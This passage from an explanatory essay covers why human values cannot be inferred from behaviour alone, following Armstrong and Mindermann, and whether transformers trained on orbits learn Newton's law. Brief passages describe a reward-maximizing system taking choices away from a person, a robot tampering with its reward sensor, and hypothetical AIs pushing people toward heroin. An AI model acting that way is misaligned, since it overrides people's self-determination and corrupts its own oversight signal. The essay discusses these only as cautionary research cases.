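| R | Wants coffee and water, weak in the evening | Coffee, water | 2 | 0 |
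| R_π | Wants whatever he does | Coffee, wine | 0 | 2 |
| −R_π | Wants the opposite of whatever he does | Tea, water | 0 | 2 |
| −R | Wants tea and wine, weak in the morning | Tea, wine | −2 | 4 |
| Zero | Wants nothing | Any | −2 to 2 | 0 to 4 |

All five accounts correctly predict coffee and wine every day, so an observer who scored them by predictive accuracy, as pretraining scores a model, would give them the same score.

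Even the first row raises a concern. The man gets a value of 0 when left to himself, and a system that maximizes R can raise this to 2 by taking the evening choice away from him. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system with the right reward function would have a reason to take control from anyone who isn't fully rational, and that their framework does not yet include ideas like self-determination.

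### How badly an ignorant system must do

A cautious system might try to find a course of action that is tolerable whatever the man wants. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proved a limit on how well this can work. The result concerns agents that receive false information about their reward. For example, a household robot might find that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. If any kind of error is possible, the robot can't tell whether standing in the shower really is that valuable or whether it should be baking cakes instead.

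Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to planners, which can distort what behavior shows about wants just as a broken sensor distorts a reward. Here π stands for the AI system's own policy, and Reg(π, R) for its regret if the person's reward function is R:

max Reg(π, R) over all R ≥ ½ · max Reg(π′, R) over all π′ and R

Whatever the system does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst regret that any policy could incur under any reward function. The proof pairs each reward function R with its negative, −R. Let M be the best total that any policy can achieve under R, and m the worst. If the system's policy earns v under R, it earns −v under −R, where the best possible total is −m. Its regret is therefore M − v under R and v − m under −R. These add up to M − m, the worst possible regret under R, so at least one of them must be half of that or more.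 Choosing R to make M − m as large as possible gives the bound.

In the man's case the worst possible regret is 4, so the bound is 2. A system that flips a coin for each drink achieves this. Its expected value under his reward function is 0, which is 2 short of the best, and its regret would be no greater under any other reward function between −1 and 1. A system that knows the man's behavior perfectly but assumes nothing about his planner cannot guarantee a better result than flipping coins, which requires no information about him.

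*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar bound for smaller sets of reward functions, as long as they are varied enough. Someone who assumes nothing can guarantee little, which is not very surprising. A conference reviewer of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) thought this part of the paper added little to what Everitt and colleagues had already shown, and that the main contribution was the argument about simplicity.

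### Why simplicity does not select the right pair

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. This principle, Occam's razor, rules out most absurd theories in other fields, so we might expect it to rule out the theory that the man wants only orange juice. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of an object.

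Take the simplest compatible pair, whatever it may be. A few lines of code apply its planner to its reward function and so produce π. A few more turn π into R_π and attach the greedy planner, which needs little more than a loop that looks for the largest number. The resulting program outputs a degenerate pair, and it is only slightly longer than the program for the simplest pair. With K for complexity and p_g for the greedy planner,

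K(p_g, R_π) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

where c is the length of the extra code. If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the extra code takes 200 (both numbers are invented), the account on which the man wants whatever he does takes at most 1,000,200. The same reasoning applies to the other degenerate pairs. The reversed pair costs only two minus signs more than the true one, and going back from the reversed pair costs two minus signs as well, so the complexities of the two can't differ by much in either direction.

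This result depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the string "0" stands for the man's true planner and reward function and everything else takes millions of symbols. The right answer would then be the simplest, but only because the designer had built it into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict their result to "c-reasonable" languages, in which none of the conversions above adds more than c bits. They leave how small c must be to intuition, and there is no accepted definition of a reasonable language. Ordinary programming languages surely qualify, since negating a function or searching for a maximum takes a line or two.

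A more serious weakness is that the inequality places the degenerate pairs near the minimum complexity, but they could still be more complex than the true pair. The usual prior halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of complexity. If the true pair were the simplest and the degenerate pairs were 200 bits more complex, the prior would favor the true pair over each of them by a factor of 2²⁰⁰.

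Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the true pair is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In one well-known experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable account of these people has to separate bias from taste in each price. The degenerate pairs don't have to do this, because under each of them the person is either never mistaken or always mistaken. Philosophers and economists have also long looked for a simple way to infer reasonable preferences from behavior, without finding one.

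These considerations are suggestive, and Armstrong and Mindermann present their conclusion as a conjecture. It would be false if the shortest way to compute what a person does were to compute what they want and then how they fall short of it. The degenerate pairs would then have to include the true pair in order to compute π, which would make them slightly longer. This is possible because a complicated mind can be the simplest explanation of complicated behavior. But it seems unlikely that a brain divides neatly into wants and a procedure for pursuing them, and the shortest program for a person's behavior may contain nothing that we would recognize as either. The reversed pair is a problem whether or not the conjecture is true, because even if the true pair were a few bits shorter, the difference would only reflect the choice of notation.

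Changing the measure of simplicity does not seem to help much. Requiring a simple reward function favors the account in which the person wants nothing, and requiring a simple planner favors the one with a greedy planner. Counting running time as well as program length still leaves the degenerate pairs, at least if planners can read the code of the reward functions they receive. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would probably still allow a mixed account, with an indifferent planner in some situations and a greedy one in the rest.

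Machine learning methods favor some of the rules that fit the data over others, but this is not the same as favoring low Kolmogorov complexity. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah discusses the difference in his introduction to *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, Armstrong's informal version of the argument. He writes that the proof does not clearly extend to the techniques that machine learning uses to favor simple models, though he takes it as a sign that they would not be enough. This seems fair. A neural network's inductive bias might favor reasonable accounts of people, but accurate prediction does not reward that bias, so it would have to come from somewhere else.

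### General relativity and the angels

Scientists may feel that every field has this problem and that it is harmless. In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong makes the comparison with physics by proposing a rival to general relativity, in which tiny invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity describes. The two theories make identical predictions, so no experiment will ever favor one over the other. We reject the angels as an unnecessary complication, but the choice has no practical effect, since an engineer who believed in them would build the same satellites.

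With values, the choice between theories that make the same predictions has practical consequences. All the accounts in the table predict the same order from the man, but the drink a system served him would depend on which account it acted on. A commenter on Armstrong's post gives a more disturbing pair of examples. One AI system might conclude that people who drink coffee every morning would rather not need it, and help them cut down. Another might conclude that people really want heroin, because those who try it act as if they want more, and that everyone else is making a mistake by not trying it. Each system could predict human behavior perfectly with a suitable theory of human error.

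The unobservable part of a theory can matter in physics too. According to another comment on the post, the existence of the angels would matter to someone who cared about angels. But this is a curiosity in physics, whereas an AI system meant to give people what they want has to get the unobservable part right to do its job. Its builder therefore needs more than acceptance in van Fraassen's sense, which requires believing only that a theory is right about what can be observed.

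The degenerate pairs are open to the objection that they are tricks. R_π merely relabels the person's behavior as his goal, and philosophers tend not to be impressed by such rivals. Stanford (2023), in *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, makes this point about a rival theory that consists only of another theory's observable consequences. In his view, underdetermination was supposed to involve different accounts of how nature works behind the phenomena. This is a good reason not to take R_π seriously as psychology, but it doesn't apply to the man who wants wine and can't resist coffee. His case offers an account of what lies behind the behavior, and that account fits many real people.

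### Shared assumptions about mistakes

People judge all the time what others want and which of their actions are mistakes, and they often agree, so it must be possible to infer these things from behavior. For example, someone who sees a friend walk into a glass door assumes it was an accident.

Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people make this inference, and they conclude that people must rely on more than observation to do so. People also need what they call normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. One such assumption could be that people rarely want what they regularly regret, which would rule out R_π for the man. The theorem therefore still allows us to know what people want, but it implies that part of this knowledge comes from somewhere other than behavior, and that an AI system needs that part too.

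In the comments on *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, one reader argues that a few obvious constraints would be enough to rule out the unreasonable reward functions. A man who picks up a kitchen knife and makes a sandwich, when he could have stabbed himself, has shown that many frightening reward functions are not his. Armstrong replies that excluding particular reward functions is easy, but that very many unreasonable ones remain, and that adding enough constraints to exclude them all comes close to writing down the right answer by hand. The reader is right that one constraint can remove a whole class of reward functions at once. But making the sandwich is evidence against a desire to be stabbed only if we assume that the man was acting on his wants at that moment, which is itself a normative assumption. That assumption is easy to accept in the knife example, but harder to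 accept when someone drinks wine, because they may be drinking against their own wishes.

People's assumptions also agree less in hard cases than in easy ones. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behavior in systematically different ways. In another study, participants disagreed about which choices between gambles were rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued with them. The order of questions in a survey can also change what people say they value. An AI system that adopted human assumptions about mistakes would therefore have to adopt those of particular people at a particular time.

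Developers already make such assumptions. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) write that any method that learns a reward function from human feedback assumes, explicitly or not, a model of how people form preferences, and that a poor model can lead to a poor estimate of what people want. They studied whether one could influence people to express their preferences in a way that better fits the assumed model. The usual noisy-choice model, which treats people's errors as purely random, is also a normative assumption, and it is false for almost everyone.

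### Assumptions recorded in text

For language models, the most important reply is that people have written their normative assumptions down. Psychology papers describe hundreds of biases, novels explain why characters act against their own interests, and advice columns largely work out what people want from what they do. A model that has learned to predict all this text may have learned those assumptions too.

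Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, considers this possibility in detail. Formally, the theorem still applies, because writing is also behavior. A system that knows everything people have written can treat all of it as acts people wanted to perform. On the greedy account, for example, the man says every week that he should drink less because he wants to say so. To treat his words as information about what he wants, the system must also assume that he is sincere.

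But a few assumptions might be enough for a system to infer the rest. In Armstrong's optimistic scenario, programmers label a few examples, such as marking a case of anchoring as a bias. The system generalizes from these, works out roughly what a preference is, and can then treat the psychology literature as evidence, not just as something people produced. In his pessimistic scenario, preferences, beliefs and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate them. Anchoring, for instance, looks formally much like a taste and has little in common with hindsight bias or racial bias. The system would then form categories that match ours on the labeled examples but differ elsewhere, and greater intelligence would not correct this because the categories themselves would be wrong.

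Armstrong illustrates the difficulty with a remark by Herodotus that civil strife is as much worse than a united war effort as war is worse than peace. No sensible reader would program a machine with the remark as it stands. We first ask whether the quotation is genuine, what Herodotus had lived through, and what has changed since. To answer, we use our knowledge of how people form opinions, which the system was supposed to learn from the text.

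The optimistic scenario looks more plausible now than it did in 2020. Current language models can explain anchoring, tell sarcasm from sincerity and discuss whether a particular regret is genuine, all without having been given a formal definition of a preference. They have clearly learned to apply many of the same assumptions people do, although whether they have learned values or only how people talk about them is a separate, empirical question. The theorem is therefore much less discouraging in practice, because a developer may be able to get a reasonable reward function by directing a model to the theory of human error it has absorbed, without having to write one down.

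The developer still has to choose. The training text contains both temperance pamphlets and wine columns, and a good predictor must be able to continue either. The pamphlets treat the man's evening glass as a lapse, while the columns treat his weekly regret as leftover puritanism. To predict accurately, a model must know when each view is likely to appear, but that knowledge does not settle which view to use when deciding what to serve him.

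### Brains, speech and experiments

Another objection is that the theorem concerns only policies, but we can also examine a person's brain, ask him what he wants, and run experiments on him.

The objection is a good one for brains, where two different mechanisms can produce the same policy and looking inside can tell them apart. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example of this themselves. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to win Bob's affection by letting him beat her and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, and the call fits both. But if Alice were a computer program, we could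 tell the two cases apart by reading her code. The program would either estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above one half, or estimate it from Bob's behavior and call if it was below one half.

Reading the code settles the question only if the variables mean what their names suggest. A brain has no variable names, so somebody has to work out which activity represents the chance of winning. We could instead watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand, but as Armstrong and Mindermann remark, we would then interpret the new behavior using many assumptions that we no longer notice. Looking inside therefore adds evidence, but it replaces an assumption about which behavior counts as a mistake with an assumption about what the parts of the mechanism represent. The second assumption may well be easier to check, because neuroscientists can stimulate a brain area and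 see what changes, whereas nobody can directly test whether an action was a mistake.

Speech does less to resolve the underdetermination, because a complete policy already includes every answer the person would give to every question. But what people say and what they do can be biased in different ways. Sammy Martin, commenting on *Learning human preferences*, suggests comparing the two. People tend to act less patiently than they approve of acting, and if their underlying preferences are the same in both cases, the difference must come from bias. The man's orders and regrets differ in this way. Comparing them shows that something interferes with at least one of them, which his orders alone could not show. To conclude that it interferes with the orders, we have to assume that he is more reliable when he talks than when he drinks. Armstrong found the suggestion useful, and Martin thought that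 some labels would still be necessary, though perhaps many fewer.

Experiments help under similar conditions. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that under one type of fixed bias, an observer who sees only actions can never distinguish biased users from unbiased users who are in a different environment. For confirmation bias, in which a person's existing beliefs affect what he learns, the observer can identify the bias by inserting a series of trials that give no reward. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because their policy π already includes the person's response to every experiment. The experiment works because the researchers limited the possible biases to a few types in advance. The bar owner could likewise take wine off the menu for two weeks and see whether the man seems relieved. This would be informative, provided she is right about what relief looks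 like and his relief reflects what he would endorse.

### Acting without settling the question

An AI system might not need to settle on a single reward function. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski (2026) criticizes the habit of choosing one theory among many that fit the data, and he doubts that simplicity is a good basis for the choice. He knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true, and he thinks philosophers have not shown that preferring them leads to better decisions. He proposes working out the possibilities consistent with the data and some credible assumptions, and then choosing a policy that does reasonably well across all of them.

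Suppose the system assumes that the man's true reward function is either R or R_π. Both favor coffee, so it can serve him coffee with confidence. In the evening, whether wine or water is better depends on which function is correct. Serving wine has a regret of 2 if R is correct, while serving water has a regret of 1 if R_π is correct, because R_π gives 1 to wine and 0 to water. A system that minimizes worst-case regret will therefore serve water.

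But this answer depends on the scale of the reward functions. Multiplying R_π by three does not change what it predicts or recommends, which is why the ambiguity of scale seemed harmless. After the multiplication, though, serving water risks a regret of 3 while serving wine still risks only 2, so the cautious choice is wine. A system that hedges between reward functions has to know how much is at stake under each, and the man's behavior does not reveal this either.

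Hedging still has a large practical advantage, because it shows where the possible reward functions differ. The system can serve the coffee and ask about the wine. But this works only if the system has ruled out −R, the reward function of the man who wants tea and can't resist coffee. If −R is still possible, the system can't be sure he wants the coffee, and it has no more reason to trust his answer than his order.

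## Epicycles: accurate prediction from the wrong structure

For about fourteen centuries, astronomers predicted the positions of the planets by combining circular motions around empty points in space. They had the causes wrong, but their predictions were good enough to stay in use into the sixteenth century. An epicycle-style model predicts well by combining flexible parts that do not correspond to the causes of what it predicts. A language model could be an epicycle-style model of people, and it might then predict almost all of their behavior correctly without any part of the model corresponding to what they value.

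Planetary orbits are a good test case for this possibility because physicists agree on the law that governs them. Researchers have trained neural networks on orbits and tested whether the networks learned that law.

### Circles on circles

Seen from Earth, Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every two years it stops, moves westward for some weeks and then resumes its eastward drift. Greek astronomers explained this with two circles, and Ptolemy developed the idea in detail in the second century AD. In this model, the planet moves around a small circle, the epicycle, whose center moves around a larger circle, the deferent. On the part of the epicycle nearest Earth, the planet moves around the epicycle in the opposite direction to the epicycle's center, and faster, so it appears to go backward.

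Complex numbers make this easy to write down. A point with coordinates x and y becomes the number z = x + iy, and a point moving around a circle of radius R at a constant angular speed ω becomes R · exp(iωt), where t is time. To put one circle on another, we add them. With any number of circles, the position is

z(t) = Σ cₖ · exp(iωₖt), with the sum running over the circles

The size of each cₖ is the radius of a circle, and its angle shows where on the circle the motion starts. If a path repeats itself after a time T, the speeds ωₖ can all be whole multiples of 2π/T, and Fourier analysis, which mathematicians developed long after Ptolemy, gives the rest:

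cₖ = (1/T) · ∫ z(t) · exp(−2πikt/T) dt, with the integral running from 0 to T

Enough circles can approximate any smooth path of this kind as closely as we like. Christián Carman and Ramiro Serra showed this by drawing Homer Simpson with 1,000 epicycles. A good fit with many circles is therefore weak evidence about what moves a planet, because the circles could fit its path whatever moved it.

### Mars to within one percent

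Johannes Kepler found in the early seventeenth century that Mars moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, and moves faster when closer to the sun. A few circles combined can closely approximate this motion.

Put the sun at z = 0 and the planet's closest approach to it on the positive x-axis. Let a be half the length of the ellipse and e its eccentricity, which is zero for a circle. The mean anomaly M is an angle that grows at a constant rate, from 0 at closest approach to 360 degrees one orbit later. The planet itself does not move at a constant rate, so its position depends on a second angle E:

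M = E − e · sin E

z/a = cos E − e + i · √(1 − e²) · sin E

When e is small, E is roughly M + e · sin M. Substituting this and dropping everything that contains e² or higher powers gives cos E ≈ cos M − e/2 + (e/2) · cos 2M and sin E ≈ sin M + (e/2) · sin 2M. With u = exp(iM), the orbit becomes

z/a ≈ u − 3e/2 + (e/2)u²

The first term is a circle around which the planet moves at a constant speed. The second moves the center of that circle away from the sun, and the third is a small epicycle that turns twice per orbit. The eccentricity of Mars is 0.093, so the center of its circle is 0.14a from the sun and its epicycle has a radius of 0.047a.

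The formula is exact when Mars is nearest to the sun and when it is farthest away. It is least accurate a quarter of an orbit before or after closest approach, where it is off by about e²a, which is 0.9 percent of a, or about two million kilometers. Most of this error is in the distance from the sun. The direction from the sun to Mars is never off by more than about e²/4 radians, or 7 arcminutes, which is a quarter of the width of the full moon. Adding two more small circles and slightly adjusting the main one would bring the error in position below 0.1 percent of a.

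Ptolemy got the same result without the small epicycle. He moved the center of the deferent away from Earth and placed a third point, the equant, equally far from the center on the opposite side. Motion along the deferent looks uniform from the equant. For an orbit around the sun, with the center at −e and the equant at −2e, a point in direction M from the equant is about 1 + e · cos M away from it. Its position is −2e + (1 + e · cos M)u, which is again u − 3e/2 + (e/2)u² because u · cos M = (u² + 1)/2. Kepler's ellipse and Ptolemy's equant differ only by terms of order e².

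The large epicycle that Ptolemy gave Mars, by contrast, reproduces Earth's orbit around the sun. The epicycle is necessary because Mars's position relative to Earth is Mars's position relative to the sun minus Earth's position relative to the sun, and the deferent and equant reproduce only Mars's orbit. Ptolemy's model therefore contained Earth's motion, but only someone who already suspected that Earth moves would have found it there.

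### What the circles leave out

Differentiating the formula for z twice gives the planet's acceleration, which agrees with Newton's inverse-square law to first order in e. The 0.9 percent error in position becomes an error of up to 3.5 percent of the typical acceleration. In a sense, then, the circles contain information about gravity. But we wouldn't know from the circles alone to differentiate twice, and we also need Newton's second law and the planet's mass to turn the acceleration into a force. We can't work out the mass from the circles, because when the sun is much heavier than the planet, making the planet ten times heavier barely changes its path.

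Epicycles fitted to Mars also can't predict the path of a comet, whereas Newton's law can, given the comet's position and velocity. Le Verrier used Newton's law to discover Neptune from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. An astronomer using epicycles could have matched those irregularities by adding a small circle, and would have had no reason to look for another planet.

Ptolemy's model also did not determine the planets' distances. Doubling both of Mars's circles doubles its distance but leaves its direction in the sky unchanged, so observations of direction could fix only the ratio of the circles' sizes. Copernicus realized that the large epicycles all reflected Earth's motion and should therefore be the same size. *Dispelling myths and highlighting history of the heliocentric model*, from Physics Today, describes the great advance as the collapse in the number of parts, since a single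 orbit for Earth could replace all these epicycles. By making this replacement, Copernicus also established a relative scale for the whole solar system. Mars's epicycle has about 0.66 times the radius of its deferent, so Mars must be about 1/0.66 = 1.5 times as far from the sun as Earth is.

### The legend of the added epicycles

In a popular version of this history, medieval astronomers kept adding epicycles as observations improved, until the Ptolemaic system became too complex and Copernicus replaced it with a simpler one. The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* stated in the 1960s that astronomers were using 40 to 60 epicycles for each planet by the thirteenth century. According to other accounts, Ptolemy's system used 80 circles and Copernicus's used 34.

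Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, tested this story by recomputing the tables that astronomers used. The thirteenth-century Alfonsine Tables were based on Ptolemy's original theory, with a displaced center, an equant and a single epicycle for each of the outer planets, and they kept almost all of his numbers. Gingerich used them to compute daily planetary positions for three centuries. The results matched the predictions of Johannes Stoeffler, the most successful maker of planetary tables in the early sixteenth century, so closely that Stoeffler must have used the same simple system. Astronomers also recorded hardly any observations before 1450, so they had little reason to add circles. AIP's *The Greatest Myth in the History of Astronomy* (2017) announces a lecture by Gingerich meant to correct the same legend.

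The Copernican system was not simpler by this measure either. Gingerich counts 18 circles in Copernicus's model of the motions of the sun, moon and planets in longitude, and 15 in Ptolemy's. Copernicus needed extra epicycles because he had given up the equant.

The phrase "adding epicycles" is thus unfair to Ptolemy's followers, although the mathematics behind it is sound. The real history is more useful for the question about values, because for decades a model with the sun in the right place predicted about as well as one with Earth in the middle. Before Copernicus, predictions of Mars's position were sometimes wrong by as much as 5 degrees, and in 1625 the tables based on his work still had errors of nearly 5 degrees, so nobody could have chosen between the models by their accuracy. Kepler later gave up circular orbits because of a much smaller error. His circular model disagreed with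 Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars by 8 arcminutes, which an astronomer content with average performance would have ignored.

### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a neural network trained to predict orbits would learn Newton's laws. A foundation model is a large pretrained model that developers adapt to many tasks, and its appeal rests on the hope that learning to predict teaches it something deeper.

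They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They turned the positions into tokens by dividing each coordinate into 7,000 bins, then trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next token. On solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² above 0.9999). One step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the planet's last position.

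Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe to find out how the network made these predictions. It examines how a network generalizes from a few examples, whereas an ordinary probe reads a quantity off the network's internal activity. A learner's inductive bias is the set of rules it tends to adopt when it generalizes beyond its data. If a learner has understood orbits in Newton's way, its generalizations should depend on the state of the system, which consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

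In one of their simpler tests, an agent starts at position 1 on a line of five positions and can step right, step left or stay. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, train the pretrained network on 100 labeled sequences, and look at how it labels new ones. They repeat this with 100 different random labelings. A network that keeps track of position should give the two sequences the same label every time. It should also give different labels to sequences that end at different positions in some of the labelings.

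The two measures follow from this. If m(x) is the label that the network predicts for sequence x, then

- respecting states = P(m(x) = m(x′)), for sequences x and x′ that lead to the same state
- distinguishing states = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′)), for sequences that lead to different states

Both probabilities are taken over the random labelings and the pairs of sequences. Two different positions receive the same random label half the time, so even a perfect network would not reach 1 on the second measure. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale both measures so that an uninformative model scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. A network needs to score well on both, because it could respect states perfectly by giving every sequence the same label.

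Because orbits have continuous states, Vafa and colleagues used a more general version of the test. They trained the transformer on small datasets whose outputs were simple functions of the Newtonian state, then compared its generalizations with those of an "oracle", a model given the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in very similar states.

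### Five laws of gravity

In a more concrete test, Vafa and colleagues trained the transformer further on the true gravitational forces at 1 percent of the points in our solar system, and it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in about 10,000 solar systems and used symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits, to find the law its predictions followed. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The search returned F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)) on one sample of solar systems and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) on another. Five samples gave five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. The same search applied to the oracle's predictions recovered the correct law all five times.

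A light planet's mass is almost impossible to infer from positions, so the task itself may have been impossible. The experiment partly allows for this. In the first test, scaling the forces within each solar system removed the effect of constant masses. In the second, the training data included two true forces from every test orbit, so the transformer had only to work out the effect of distance. The researchers also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and the search returned F ∝ m₁/exp(r). The oracle still had an advantage, because it received the masses as input and the transformer had to infer them. But a network that had learned anything like Newton's law should have got the dependence on distance right.

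The strange formulas are weaker evidence, because symbolic regression returns a formula for any input, and noisy predictions from the transformer would also produce a different formula for each sample. Vafa and colleagues write that the transformer extrapolates as if it constructed a different law for each sample, but it may equally have had no law of force at all.

### Boards that look alike from the next move

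The tests on the line of positions and on the board game Othello suggest what these networks learned instead. On the line, every network's top prediction was always a legal move. But with five positions, the transformer scored only 0.48 for respecting states and 0.68 for distinguishing them. An LSTM, an older type of network that carries a running summary from one token to the next, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

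In Othello, two players place pieces on a 64-square board, and the state is the whole board. After training on 20 million games, all the networks chose legal moves more than 99 percent of the time. The transformer scored 0.70 for respecting states and 0.62 for distinguishing them. The same network without pretraining scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to predict moves did not improve the first score, and it lowered the second.

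Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping boards by their legal next moves. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and a network that only has to predict the next move can treat them as one. The scores fit this explanation. The transformer scored 0.46 for distinguishing boards that allow the same moves and 0.63 for distinguishing boards that allow different ones, and the other networks showed the same pattern. When the researchers trained a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong but the set of legal moves right.

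On the line, positions 2, 3 and 4 also allow the same moves. This may be why the transformer did worse than the LSTM. A transformer can use the whole sequence at every step to compute only whether the agent has reached an end, whereas an LSTM has to carry the position forward to compute this later.

Vafa and colleagues also trained the Othello networks to tell which player had more pieces on the board, which depends only on the current position. The pretrained transformer was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for the one without pretraining. Predicting moves had evidently taught it a good deal about the board, but not enough for it to group games by board position by default.

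A language model could group people in the same way, by what they are likely to say next. It would then group a man who sincerely regrets his drinking with one who is repeating his doctor's advice.

### Language models as physicists

Unlike the orbit transformer, language models are trained on text that explains Newton's laws. Vafa and colleagues tested three of the leading models of mid-2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model a planet's position at 450 points in time and the strength of the force at 10 of them, and asked it to predict the strength at the rest. They told the models that the planet was orbiting the sun, but not that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. All three models could presumably have stated the law of gravitation if asked, so their difficulty was in recognizing that it applied. But the researchers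 tested each model on only five solar systems, without the full inductive bias probe, and newer models may do much better.

Panchekha, in *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, disguised the problem more thoroughly. He simulated thirty years of observations of a sun and a planet like Mars and told ChatGPT Pro that they came from a "nanocircuit" experiment. The model found the periods in the data and tried adding more and more harmonics, which amounts to adding epicycles. It then found that the sum of two circles fit well, which corresponds to a planet circling the sun, but after 67 minutes it had not arrived at ellipses. When Panchekha told it the answer, it reanalyzed the data and agreed that they supported it. This was a single run. He says he may have made the task too hard by hiding that the measurements were angles on a sphere, but his impression is that it was solvable and too hard for the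 model.

In *DiscoverPhysics*, a larger test from May 2026, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues scored prediction and explanation separately. They built 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as invisible particles or forces that change over time. Eleven language models could run experiments in each world before submitting a written explanation and a program that predicted how particles move. To pass, a model needed a small prediction error and a high score for its explanation, which another language model graded against criteria written by experts. The strongest models passed about half the worlds and consistently failed where they had to discover something hidden. The model with the lowest prediction error did not have the best explanations, and it gained less from additional experiments. Wiemann and colleagues take this as a sign that it fitted the data without revising its idea of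 how the world worked. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, a benchmark from September 2026, similarly found that language models struggle to balance predictive fit with scientific validity when looking for laws in real data.

### From Kepler to Newton

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues at Stanford replied to the orbit experiment in *From Kepler to Newton*. They argue that the transformer failed to find Newton's law because of specific design choices, and that changing those choices produces a different result.

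Liu and colleagues first examined how the trained transformer released by Vafa and colleagues represents the bins. When training starts, a transformer has no information about which bins are adjacent, so bin 3,500 is no more closely related to bin 3,501 than to bin 12, and the network has to learn the geometry of space from the data. Liu and colleagues tried to recover each bin's position from its embedding, the list of numbers by which the network represents a token. The best linear fit had an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit plotted with the fitted positions breaks up into four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents a planet's distance from the sun this poorly will have trouble computing a force that depends on that distance.

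In a simpler, one-dimensional test they measured how the quality of this map depends on the number of bins V and the number of training tokens D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15

According to this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Fine bins allow precise predictions but make it harder to learn the geometry.

The poor map probably explains only part of the failure. The transformer predicted positions almost perfectly, so the network must have contained accurate information about them, perhaps in a form that a linear fit could not recover. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map could be stored nonlinearly.

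Liu and colleagues instead dropped the bins and gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that accumulate when the network takes its own predictions as input, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. They solved it by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every training set size they tried.

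Even then, the network did not learn Newton's law. Liu and colleagues used linear probes on a network that could see the past 100 positions. The probes recovered the shape and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less accurately (R² of about 0.9). They call this a Keplerian model because it seems to fit an ellipse to the planet's past positions and continue the curve. An ellipse describes an orbit better than a stack of circles does, but neither includes the cause of the motion.

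The final change was to let the network see only the two most recent positions. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² · (acceleration at time t)

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the third comes from gravity. Two positions are too few to determine an ellipse without the law of gravitation, so the network has to compute the acceleration in some form. The probes now recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999, while the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. Between these two extremes, the network gradually became more Keplerian and less Newtonian as the context grew.

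| Network | Positions as | Context | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vafa and colleagues | 7,000 bins per coordinate | Up to 1,000 observations | Very accurate orbits, no sign of Newton's law |
| Liu and colleagues, long context | Continuous numbers | 100 positions | Ellipse R² 0.998, force R² 0.9 |
| Liu and colleagues, short context | Continuous numbers | 2 positions | Ellipse R² 0.9, force R² 0.999 |

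### What the probes can establish

Probes can find a quantity that a network barely uses in its predictions. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) trained a small network to predict the next state of a pendulum and could read the pendulum's energy off the network's internal activity with an R² of 1.00. They then replaced the part of the activity that carried the energy with its value from a different state. The predictions hardly changed, and the correlation between the change in energy and the change in output was −0.01. When they used the same activity to predict how high the pendulum would swing, which depends on energy, that correlation was 0.97. In a system that obeyed Kepler's laws, the energy was again readable but made almost no difference to the next predicted position.

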